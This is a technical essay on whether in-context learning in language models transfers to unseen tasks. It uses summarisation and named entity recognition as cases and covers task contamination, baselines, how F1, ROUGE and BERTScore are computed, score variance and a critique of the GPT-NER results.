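# Does in-context learning transfer to unseen tasks? Summarisation, named entity recognition and the evidence such claims need

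## What in-context learning is and what "unseen task" can mean

In in-context learning (ICL), the user puts instructions or worked examples of a task into a language model's prompt, and the model does the task with its weights unchanged. The method became famous with OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic after a handful of examples. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often describe such results as transfer to unseen tasks. The strength of that claim depends on what was new to the model and on how well a simpler method would have done on the same test.

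Two long-standing NLP tasks show the difficulty well. Summarisation shortens a text while keeping its main points. Named entity recognition (NER) marks the names in a text and gives each a type, such as person or organisation.

### How a prompt sets a task

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it that are set by training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights,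 on 300 billion tokens.

Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and only the text can change what the model does. Here is a prompt for NER:

```
Mark the people (PER), organisations (ORG) and places (LOC).

Text: Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich.
Names: Maria Lopez = PER; Siemens = ORG; Munich = LOC

Text: Oxfam has opened an office in Nairobi.
Names: Oxfam = ORG; Nairobi = LOC

Text: Kenji Sato left Toyota for a rival in Turin.
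Names:
```

A text that has followed a pattern twice will probably follow it a third time, so the most likely continuation is "Kenji Sato = PER; Toyota = ORG; Turin = LOC". The model computes p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x), where the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K) are the K worked examples, x is the new input, y is a possible answer and θ stands for the weights. The model conditions on the examples, but they don't change θ, so they don't affect its answers to the next user.

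Each worked pair is a demonstration. A prompt with a small number of them is few-shot, and a prompt with none is zero-shot, like this one for summarisation:

```
Summarise the following article in one sentence.

The town council voted on Tuesday to close the swimming pool on Mill Road. Repairs would have cost £2 million, and visitor numbers had halved since 2019. The pool will shut in March.

Summary:
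```

"Few-shot" refers to the number of examples in the prompt, but the researcher may have used many more labelled examples to develop that prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, and drew them at random from the task's training set. Where a separate labelled set existed for tuning, they used it to test several numbers of demonstrations and kept the best.

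Demonstrations can also help without teaching anybody's idea of the task. LAMBADA is a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on it zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot, and the explanation Brown and colleagues give is that a language model has no way of knowing that the answer must be exactly one word, until examples make this plain. (The zero-shot prompt also used a different layout, so the ten points are not a clean measure of what the examples added.)

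Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights through further training on examples of a task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions, so that the model follows new instructions. *The Flan Collection* (2023), a large set of such tasks, includes prompts with and without demonstrations, so instruction tuning can also train a model to use demonstrations.

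### The claim in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues' claims were mainly about model size. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did, "sometimes even reaching competitiveness with prior state-of-the-art finetuning approaches". Three tests of factual question answering show that few-shot scores were competitive only in some cases. The figures are percentages of correct answers. T5-11B+SSM is a fine-tuned model that answers from memory, as GPT-3 had to, while RAG is a fine-tuned system that can look up documents.

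| Test | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | T5-11B+SSM | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 44.5 |

GPT-3 won on TriviaQA and lost on the other two. On some tests, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, it did little better than chance. The paper sorts its datasets into nine categories, and neither summarisation nor NER is among them, so extending the claim to those tasks requires separate evidence.

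Brown and colleagues did not claim that the tasks were new to GPT-3 either. They wrote that their terms were meant to "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from training. They described a spectrum that runs from having seen demonstrations just like those in the test, to knowing the task in another format, to adapting to a particular style of a familiar task, to learning a skill from nothing. They thought translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words might be learned from the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later named the two possibilities task recognition and task learning.

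Some later definitions are less careful. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, defines ICL as a frozen model performing "new tasks" from a few examples. Under that definition, every success counts as transfer. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, keeps the broader sense and notes that practitioners often use the narrower one. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) challenges the narrower sense with evidence. It argues that ICL meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in a large set of experiments that ICL has limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

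### Four things that can be new

An unseen task is one absent from training, but people use "unseen" for at least four different ways a test can differ from the training data.

Sometimes only the examples are new, as when a model that has been trained to mark people and companies in news reports is tested on other news reports. This is the ordinary test in machine learning, where researchers randomly split one labelled collection into a training part and a test part. A good score rules out plain memorisation of the answers, but it may depend on quirks of that collection, so it doesn't show that the model will work on text from elsewhere. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point to a series of models that got top scores on random splits and then failed on other data.

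Sometimes "unseen" means that the dataset or the label set is new. The two are often conflated, but in NER a new dataset can have familiar labels. *GoLLIE* (2023), which describes a model fine-tuned to extract information from text, lists the labels in each of its test datasets by whether the training data had covered them. For BroadTwitter, a collection of tweets, the training data had covered every label (person, organisation and location). For a collection of texts about AI, "product" and "country" were familiar, but "algorithm", "metric" and "programming language" were new. Deciding whether a label is new takes judgement. "Country" never occurred in training, but *GoLLIE* counted it as seen because "geopolitical entity" did. *SLIMER-IT* (2024), a study of NER in Italian, scores familiar types in new kinds of text separately from types absent from training.

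An older experiment shows what happens without that separation. *A Unified MRC Framework for Named Entity Recognition* (2019) trained a standard tagger on CoNLL-2003 and tested it on OntoNotes 5.0, which has 18 entity types, only three of which were in the training data. The tagger scored 31.87%. Since it could not output a label from outside its training set, every entity it labelled correctly must have belonged to one of the three shared types.

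That problem has grown as training sets have become larger. In this literature, "zero-shot NER" means that the model had no training examples of the entity types in the test, not that the prompt had no demonstrations. In *Familiarity*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) checked whether the test types really were absent from training and found that, for some widely used training sets, more than 80% of them were present. They trained the same kind of model on five such sets and tested it on seven benchmarks. Scores were generally higher on entity types seen in training.

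They also proposed a way to measure how familiar a test label is from training. A program turns each label into a vector, compares the test label with every training label by cosine similarity, and sets negative values to zero. Each training label counts once for every time it occurs. The program then takes a weighted average of the 1,000 closest matches, giving the k-th closest a weight of 1/k. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a label with a thousand near-exact matches in training scores close to 1. The training set with the lowest average familiarity, 0.56, produced an F1 score (an accuracy measure for NER, also from 0 to 1) of 0.29, while the one with the highest, 0.90, produced 0.59. Within each model, the correlation between familiarity and F1 score was only moderate, between 0.30 and 0.52, so familiar labels are only part of the explanation.

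A new kind of task is a bigger step than a new set of labels. For example, a model might be trained on translation and question answering, with no summaries anywhere in its training data, and then be told to summarise. Success with new labels is no evidence that a model can do this, because a model that marks algorithms after training on people and places is still finding a stretch of text and naming its type. Summarisation is hard to use as an unseen task because the web is full of summaries. Scientific papers have abstracts and news stories have a line or two under the headline, so a model trained on web text has almost certainly seen summarisation, whether or not anyone intended it.

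Finally, the input-output rule can be new. Suppose the demonstrations label people as LOC and places as PER, or mark a person's name only if that person owes money. A model that only recognised the prompt as NER would give the usual labels and be wrong. Success on a new kind of task doesn't show that a model can learn a new rule from demonstrations, since the instruction "summarise" alone may be enough to make it apply a rule it already has.

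Success in one of these four cases doesn't imply success in the others, though. Swapping the labels on a well-known dataset creates a new rule on old text, and a model that scores well there may still do badly on a different collection. Hupkes and colleagues make the distinctions clearer by writing the probability of an input x together with its correct output y as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). New examples of a known task change neither factor. A new dataset with the same labels and guidelines changes p(x), the kind of text that appears. A new rule on old text changes p(y | x), and a new kind of task usually changes both.

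### What "no fine-tuning" leaves open

Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, but we can't infer from this what the developer trained it on. Developers of large models often don't disclose that. Hupkes and colleagues found that few studies of ICL examine the relationship between training and test data.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model family whose training data is public, describes a base model that was trained on instruction data before any of the usual fine-tuning. Its second stage of training used 100 billion tokens, including about 5 billion from Flan instruction data (14.8 million documents) and 1.1 billion from a second instruction set, Tulu 3. Someone could give this base model a few-shot prompt and truthfully report "no fine-tuning". The developers screened the mix for evaluation data, but such a screen removes test items and can leave other worked examples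 of the same task, a problem known as task contamination.

Assistants are trained on these tasks more openly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that 4.2% of the user prompts in its dataset were for summarisation and 1.9% were for extraction. OpenAI trained the model on good answers that hired labellers wrote to prompts like these. A request to that model for a summary is still zero-shot if the prompt contains no examples.

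*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) estimates how much earlier practice on a kind of task can affect scores. The researchers tested 56 base models whose technical reports mention no fine-tuning. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with five demonstrations in each prompt. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap fell to half a point on both tests. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones little, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

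Memorised test questions would explain the newer models' lead less well. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. None of this work involved NER or summarisation, but I see nothing in the mechanism that would limit it to exam-style tests.

### Baselines

A baseline is the score of some other method on the same test, and the choice of method decides what a comparison can show.

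A trivial baseline requires no understanding of the task. Examples include guessing labels at random, giving every item the most common label or, for news summarisation, copying the article's opening sentences. A few-shot score that doesn't beat such a baseline is no evidence that the model can do the task.

A retrieval-based baseline finds the labelled example most like the test item and reuses its answer. This baseline matters most when the researcher has picked the demonstrations for their similarity to the test input. If Siemens is labelled as an organisation in the retrieved sentence and also appears in the test sentence, a lookup table would label it correctly without a language model.

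A fine-tuned baseline shows what training on labelled data would have achieved, and ideally it starts from the same model. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so they compared prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned T5-11B. The models also differ in size, with 175 billion weights in GPT-3 and 11 billion in T5-11B, so GPT-3's win on TriviaQA could be due as much to its size as to prompting.

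Measuring what the demonstrations add also requires the same model's zero-shot score. In current models, the difference between the few-shot and zero-shot scores is often small. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, found that demonstrations gave instruction-tuned models marginal gains and sometimes slight losses, while some models without instruction tuning gained more than ten points. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked solutions in the prompt significantly lower the scores of models specialised in reasoning on reasoning problems. Using few-shot prompting as the default baseline for such a model may therefore underestimate the model and make a new method look better than it is.

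Demonstrations still help a lot on some unfamiliar problems. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes an artificial puzzle about positions in a small network of fruit names. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right when given 32 demonstrations and told to answer without reasoning first.

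## How F1 and ROUGE are computed and what they can hide

Researchers usually compare a prompted model with a baseline using F1 for NER and ROUGE for summarisation. Both scores measure how closely an output agrees with answers that people wrote beforehand. Each has several versions, which can give very different results for the same output.

### Precision, recall and F1

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of Reuters news stories in which annotators marked people, organisations, locations and "miscellaneous" names. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a headline from the collection as an example: "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend". The annotators' answers, called gold labels, are Havel (person), Czech (miscellaneous) and Albright (person). Suppose a model returns Havel (person), Czech (location) and "native Albright" (person).

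Precision is the share of the returned entities that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold entities that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

```
precision = correct / returned
recall    = correct / gold
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Researchers must separately decide which predictions count as correct. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, required an exact match of boundaries and type, a rule now known as strict span F1. According to *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing personal information from text, most NER papers still report this measure. Under this rule, only Havel counts as correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3.

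Each of the other two answers lowers F1 in two ways, because the wrong entity lowers precision and the unmatched gold entity lowers recall. If the model had returned only Havel, its precision would be 1, its recall 1/3 and its F1 1/2. A model that returns few entities can therefore score higher than one that comes close on all of them.

Looser rules give the same three answers a better score. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) reports four versions side by side:

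| Version | Boundaries | Type | Correct answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | must match | must match | Havel | 1/3 |
| Type | may overlap | must match | Havel, native Albright | 2/3 |
| Exact | must match | ignored | Havel, Czech | 2/3 |
| Partial | may overlap | ignored | all three | 1 |

A loose matching rule usually raises a prompted model's score more than a fine-tuned tagger's, because the tagger has learned from thousands of examples where the annotators drew their boundaries. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) compared nine large language models with two taggers built on BERT, an older and smaller kind of model that labels tokens instead of writing text. The texts were medical case reports with 113 entity categories. The best zero-shot model scored 0.218 when the extracted words had to match exactly and 0.337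 when one string only had to contain the other. UTH-BERT, one of the taggers, scored 0.764 and 0.836. The looser rule raised the prompted model's score by about half and the tagger's by about a tenth, but the prompted model was still far behind.

Han and colleagues compared strings, so a model didn't have to give a name's position in the sentence. Tasks scored by position are much harder for a model that writes its answers. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models to put brackets around names in CoNLL-2003, the average F1 was 93.6 out of 100. When they trained the same models to give the character positions where each name starts and ends, it was 61.6. Most of that loss presumably comes from miscounting characters, which a tagger doesn't have to count.

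Some researchers score each token separately. *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) does this on the grounds that its entities are less delicate than biomedical ones. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025) does it because exact boundaries are hard to determine in informal posts. In the Havel headline, three tokens belong to gold entities. The model marked four tokens as entities, two of them with the right type. Token-level precision is therefore 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

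Even that depends on the tagging scheme. Many datasets tag the first token of an entity as "beginning" and later tokens as "inside". The model's "Albright" is then tagged "inside" while the gold "Albright" is tagged "beginning", so F1 drops to 2/7. Plain accuracy over all seven tokens is 4/7 under the same tags, which is what a model that marked no entities would get.

With several entity types, the researcher also has to choose how to average F1. Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts for all types, so common types dominate. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the per-type scores. The CoNLL-2003 test set has 1,668 locations, 1,661 organisations, 1,617 people and 702 miscellaneous names. Suppose a model returns as many names of each type as the test set contains, and 95% are correct for the first three types but only 55% for miscellaneous names. Its micro F1 is 0.90 and its macro F1 is 0.85.

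Macro averaging tends to hurt a prompted model if the small types depend on the annotators' conventions, as "miscellaneous" does. It may help the prompted model if the small types have clear names but few training examples, because the tagger has little to learn from. Han and colleagues took their macro average over only the 48 categories with at least 20 distinct test entries, which avoids very noisy scores but leaves out the types where a tagger has the least data.

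### Answers that don't fit the format

A tagger picks a label from a fixed list for every token, so its output is always valid. A prompted model can write something that a program can't parse, or use a label that isn't on the list. Zhan and colleagues illustrate such errors with a footballer labelled "player" and with "Milan" returned for a sentence that doesn't mention it.

Suppose the model had called Czech a "nationality". If the scorer keeps that label and counts it as wrong, strict F1 is still 1/3. If the scorer discards it, the model has one correct answer out of two and F1 rises to 0.4. If the researcher treats "nationality" as "miscellaneous", F1 is 2/3.

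Researchers face a similar choice about how to score answers that can't be parsed. Suppose a model has precision and recall of 0.80 on the 90% of sentences where its output parses. Dropping the other sentences from the test gives an F1 of 0.80, while counting them as empty answers lowers recall to 0.72 and F1 to 0.76. The second method is fairer to the tagger, which had to label every sentence.

Han and colleagues used the stricter treatment throughout, scoring unusable outputs as empty and counting invented labels as errors, although they recovered complete entities from outputs that broke off early. They also tested whether formatting caused the low zero-shot scores by rerunning the models with software that allowed only valid output and listed labels. For seven of the nine models, F1 changed by between −0.014 and +0.008, so formatting explains almost none of the gap. The software reduced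 F1 from 0.150 to zero for one model that normally writes out its reasoning first.

The limit on answer length mattered far more. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned all nine models. With a limit of 900 output tokens, the eight larger ones scored between 0.817 and 0.830, below both BERT taggers (0.836 and 0.841). With limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same eight models scored between 0.882 and 0.914, above both taggers. About a fifth of the answers had hit the 900-token limit, and the input sentences for those answers contained about half of the gold entities. Anyone using only the 900-token scores would have wrongly concluded that the taggers were better.

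### ROUGE and BERTScore

A text can have many good summaries, so ROUGE, which Lin introduced in 2004, measures a summary's word overlap with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each measure, precision is the overlap divided by the length of the model's summary, recall is the overlap divided by the length of the reference, and F1 combines the two.

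If the reference is "The council will close the pool in March" and the summary is "The pool will close in March", all six words of the summary occur in the eight-word reference. Precision is therefore 6/6, recall is 6/8 and ROUGE-1 is 0.86. Three of the summary's five word pairs ("the pool", "will close" and "in March") are among the reference's seven, so ROUGE-2 is 0.50. The longest common subsequence, "the will close in March", has five words, so precision is 5/6, recall is 5/8 and ROUGE-L is 0.71.

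Two other summaries of the same news show the weakness of counting words:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool will close in March | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The council will open the pool in March | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Local baths to shut this spring | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false summary comes out on top, and a reasonable paraphrase gets nothing.

BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run both texts through a model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. A program then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by cosine. With reference tokens xᵢ and summary tokens x̂ⱼ, the score is

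```
recall    R = average over i of  max over j of  cos(xᵢ, x̂ⱼ)
precision P = average over j of  max over i of  cos(xᵢ, x̂ⱼ)
F1          = 2PR / (P + R)
```

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Measures based on matching words score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is closer in meaning. ROUGE-1, for instance, gives them 0.44 and 0.25. Comparing word vectors can capture the similarity between "imported" and "foreign".

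Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them. They compute the average score b for random pairs of unrelated sentences and report (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33, so readers need to know which version a paper uses. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore against human judgements of translations and image captions, so their tests don't show how well it agrees with human judgements of summaries.

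All of these measures favour a model that has trained on similar references. Suppose the summary above continued with "Repairs would have cost £2 million". The addition is true and perhaps useful, but the reference doesn't include it, so precision halves and ROUGE-1 falls from 0.86 to 0.60. Fine-tuning teaches a model how long the references are, how they are phrased and which details they leave out, while a zero-shot model has to guess. BERTScore forgives a change of wording but still lowers the score for unmatched content. (Readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of fine-tuned models that had higher ROUGE scores.)

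NER has the same problem, since the word "miscellaneous" doesn't indicate that "Czech" belongs in that category. Demonstrations can convey some of the dataset's conventions, so an improvement from zero-shot to few-shot may only mean that the model has picked them up.

### How much a score can move by chance

A test set is a sample of the texts it represents, so a different sample would give a different score. The bootstrap estimates how much the score would vary between samples. A program draws sentences at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, then computes F1 on it. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval.

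Han and colleagues had 433 test sentences from 36 documents. They resampled whole documents 2,000 times, because sentences from the same case report resemble one another. UTH-BERT averaged 0.836 over three training runs, and the interval for one of those runs was 0.794 to 0.863. For LLM-jp-3.1-13B, one of the fine-tuned language models, the interval was 0.857 to 0.901. Although these intervals overlap slightly, the interval for the difference between the two models, computed on each resampled set, was +0.026 to +0.078, which excludes zero. The difference varies less than the separate scores because a hard set of documents lowers both scores.

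Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder found margins of ±0.7 to ±1.3 points for the systems in their competition, which were tested on 3,684 sentences. GPT-NER, a study of GPT-3, used 100 sentences for some of its comparisons. Margins grow roughly with the square root of the factor by which the sample shrinks, so on 100 sentences they would be about ±4 to ±8 points.

Small leads on full test sets need the same caution. Zhan and colleagues report that a fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, "surpassing all pre-trained NER baselines", the best of which scored 93.64. The 0.21-point lead comes from a single training run.

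Few-shot scores also vary with the choice and order of demonstrations. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that order alone could make the difference between near state-of-the-art results and random guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues found smaller effects in *Order Matters* (2025). They drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and tried each set in ten orders, using models of up to 27 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Changing the set moved accuracy by a standard deviation of 2.25 points on average, and shuffling the same set moved it by 1.97, so two random orders of the same examples would typically score about 2 points apart. The tasks were text classification, multiple-choice questions and maths, and the figures for NER and summarisation could be different.

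Li and colleagues also found that about 250 labelled examples are enough to pick out a nearly optimal order. Lu and colleagues object that such a search is no longer truly few-shot. Their objection seems right for any comparison that counts labels, because a tagger could have been trained on those 250 examples.

The wording of the instructions also affects scores, although some of the reported effect comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that rigid answer matching exaggerates the effect, because a model may phrase a correct answer differently when the prompt is reworded, and the program then marks it wrong. Much of the sensitivity to wording disappeared when another language model judged the answers by meaning.

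### Errors in the gold labels

None of these intervals allows for annotators' mistakes. CoNLL-2003, for instance, labels the bookmaker William Hill as a person, so a model that correctly labels it an organisation loses points. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, searched the whole English corpus for such errors. They linked names to Wikipedia pages to check their types. They also trained taggers on part of the corpus, had them label sentences containing names that were not in their training data, and inspected every disagreement by hand. They changed 7.0% of all labels, and 9.4% in the test set.

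They then checked 100 apparent errors by a strong tagger on the original corpus and found that in 47 the tagger was right and the gold label was wrong. On the corrected corpus, with a tagger trained on corrected labels, the share was 6%. The best F1 rose from about 94 to 97.1. The two people who judged the errors had also made the corrections, which may have biased them in favour of the new corpus, but the drop from 47% to 6% is too large for that to explain much of it.

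These figures also suggest that the original test favours fine-tuned taggers. If the corrections are right, a model that labelled every entity correctly would disagree with nearly a tenth of the original test labels and score roughly 90 or 91. The four taggers that Rücker and Akbik trained on the original corpus scored between 92.8 and 93.9, which they could only do by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes and inconsistencies, learned from the training set. A prompted model that has never seen the corpus can't have learned these errors, so they may account for part of the gap between its score and a tagger's.

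Correcting labels can't settle every case, because some labels are matters of convention. Rücker and Akbik first labelled adjectives by the type of thing they refer to, so "Serbian" in "Serbian President" became a location. They later changed these labels back to "miscellaneous" to stay consistent with the original corpus, and released both versions. Under the first version, the model that marked "Czech" as a location would presumably have been right, and its strict F1 on the Havel headline would be 2/3.

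## GPT-3 on named entity recognition: how much came from retrieved examples

*GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3 performs comparably to fully supervised systems, meaning systems trained on the whole labelled training set. One would expect a lower score from a prompted model that has never seen CoNLL-2003, because it can't know the annotators' conventions. GPT-3's best F1 on the full test set is 90.91, against 92.8 for a fine-tuned BERT tagger. With randomly chosen demonstrations, however, it scored only 72.62. Nearly all of the improvement over that score comes from searching the labelled training set for suitable demonstrations, with the help of a fine-tuned tagger.

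### The method step by step

Each prompt asks for one type of entity. GPT-3's context window of 4,096 tokens was too small for descriptions and demonstrations of every type, so a CoNLL-2003 sentence needs four prompts and an OntoNotes sentence needs 18. Apart from some introductory wording, a prompt for locations looks like this:

```
The task is to label location entities in the given sentence.

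Input: Oxfam has opened an office in Nairobi.
Output: Oxfam has opened an office in @@Nairobi##.

Input: The markets had a quiet week.
Output: The markets had a quiet week.

Input: Kenji Sato left Toyota for a rival in Turin.
Output:
```

The model should copy the last sentence and put the markers around "Turin". A program then converts the markers into labels.

This format makes an enormous difference. Wang and colleagues compared it with two others on 100 test sentences, using 32 demonstrations. F1 was 92.68 with the markers, 29.75 when the model had to write one tag per word, and 38.73 when it had to list each entity with its position. In the per-word format GPT-3 often wrote the wrong number of tags, and in the position format it confused counts of words with counts of characters. Anyone who had tried only those two formats would have concluded that GPT-3 could hardly do NER at all. (The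 100 sentences came from the test set, which is normally a bad place to choose a format, but a gap of more than 50 points would show up on any sample.)

Miscounting also explains most of the loss that Zhan and colleagues saw when their fine-tuned models had to give character positions. Scoring only the text and type of each entity, without its position, raised average F1 from 61.6 to 92.4. In the two models they examined more closely, 81–90% of the wrong positions were off by three characters or fewer.

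Wang and colleagues chose the demonstrations in three ways. The simplest was to draw training sentences at random. Sentence-level retrieval uses a model called SimCSE to turn each sentence into a vector, then picks the training sentences whose vectors are closest to that of the test sentence. These can be poor demonstrations for NER, because "he is a soldier" is very similar to "John is a soldier" but contains no name.

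Entity-level retrieval compares tokens instead, using an NER tagger already fine-tuned on labelled data:

1. The tagger turns every token in the training set into a vector.
2. It does the same for the N tokens of the test sentence.
3. A program finds the K nearest training tokens for each test token, which gives K × N candidates.
4. It keeps the k closest candidates and puts their sentences into the prompt, with the correct labels.

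A tagger's vectors are well suited to retrieving examples. Its last layer predicts the entity type from the vector, so training pushes the vectors of same-type tokens close together. In the paper's illustration, the tagger first labels "Washington" as a location in "Obama lives in Washington", and the program then looks for training sentences with similar locations. The demonstrations given to GPT-3 therefore already reflect the tagger's prediction.

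The last step is self-verification, which is needed because GPT-3 tends to mark too many words as entities. In a headline about the sale of a Hendrix song, for example, it marked "Hendrix" as a location. The program uses a second prompt to ask GPT-3 whether the marked word is a location in that sentence, and drops the entity if the answer is no. This prompt can include worked yes-or-no examples, which the program finds with the same fine-tuned tagger.

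### Where the points came from

These are F1 scores on the full test sets. In the last three datasets, ACE2004, ACE2005 and GENIA, one entity can lie inside another. ACE2004 and ACE2005 have seven general entity types, and GENIA has five from molecular biology.

| Dataset | Random | Sentence retrieval | Entity retrieval | Entity retrieval + few-shot verification | Best supervised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
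| CoNLL-2003 | 72.62 | 84.36 | 89.97 | 90.91 | 94.6 |
| OntoNotes | 61.58 | 75.32 | 81.73 | 82.20 | 92.07 |
| ACE2004 | 48.4 | 60.68 | 73.62 | 74.2 | 88.7 |
| ACE2005 | 45.37 | 58.50 | 72.96 | 73.59 | 89.5 |
| GENIA | 41.37 | 51.68 | 64.06 | 64.42 | 83.75 |

(Several of the entity-retrieval scores are arithmetic means of precision and recall, not harmonic ones, which makes them too high by about a tenth of a point at most. The ACE2004 score for sentence retrieval is further off: the precision and recall in the paper give 58.9.)

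On CoNLL-2003, retrieval accounts for 17.4 of the 18.3 points between the first and fourth columns, and verification for the remaining 0.9. Sentence retrieval mainly helps GPT-3 find more names, raising recall from 69 to 88. Switching to entity retrieval mainly makes its answers more accurate, raising precision from 81 to 89.

Retrieval helps only if the demonstrations make the output format clear. With two or four demonstrations, random choice did better than retrieval. For a test sentence without names, the closest training sentences often had no names either, so the prompt never showed how to mark a name and GPT-3 produced output in a different format. Scores were still rising with more demonstrations when the context window was full.

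It's reasonable to call GPT-3's result on CoNLL-2003 comparable to that of a fine-tuned BERT tagger. The gap is 1.9 points on the figures in *GPT-NER*, and only 0.8 using the 91.70 that Zhan and colleagues list for the same kind of tagger. The best system's 94.6 is a slightly unfair target because that system also read the surrounding document. Its sentence-only version scores 93.64. But *GPT-NER* also calls 82.20 on OntoNotes comparable to BERT's 89.16, which is an overstatement. On the three nested datasets, GPT-3 is between 14 and 19 points behind the best system.

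On their smaller test of 100 CoNLL-2003 sentences, which they selected so that others could repeat the work cheaply, the full method scored 95.85. That is higher than the best published system's score on the full test, but the sample was easier, and the same system scored 98.04 on it. GPT-3 with random demonstrations gained even more from the sample, scoring 83.08 on it and 72.62 on the full test. On OntoNotes, the sample was about as hard for GPT-3 as the full test, with scores of 81.49 and 82.20 respectively.

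### Two missing baselines

Entity retrieval depends on a fine-tuned tagger, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well that tagger does by itself. If it is about as good as the BERT tagger in their tables, it would score around 92.8 on CoNLL-2003. Adding GPT-3 would then have lowered the score by about two points while requiring at least four long prompts per sentence. GPT-3's weights didn't change, but the system as a whole had learned from roughly 14,000 labelled sentences, so its score of 90.91 can't count as a result for NER without fine-tuning.

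The other missing baseline is a retrieval-based program that copies the label of the nearest training token, for instance LOC from "Milan" to "Turin". *Simple and Effective Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition with Structured Nearest Neighbor Learning* (2020) had already described two such methods, NNShot and StructShot.

GNN-SL, a supervised system in Wang and colleagues' tables, comes close to this comparison. It is a fine-tuned tagger that also looks up training examples when it labels a new sentence. It scores 93.2 on CoNLL-2003 and 91.39 on OntoNotes, beating GPT-3 with retrieved examples on both datasets. However, we can't tell from these scores how well copying alone would work.

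Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, who organised the CoNLL-2003 competition, describe a cruder program that copied labels from the training data. It marked a name only if the name had appeared there with a single type, and it chose the longest match when several were possible. On the English data its F1 was 59.61, with precision of 71.91 and recall of 50.90, so exact look-up got about half of the test entities right. On the German data its F1 was 30.30. This baseline sets a low floor for what label copying can score, because it can't connect "Turin" to "Milan" and it skips any name with more than one type in the training data.

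The English corpus also suits copying because all of it comes from one news agency within a few months, and many lines follow set patterns. In examples that Wang and colleagues print, sentence retrieval found the same South Korean results headline three times for a test headline about football. For a dateline from the United Arab Emirates, it found four datelines from Dubai.

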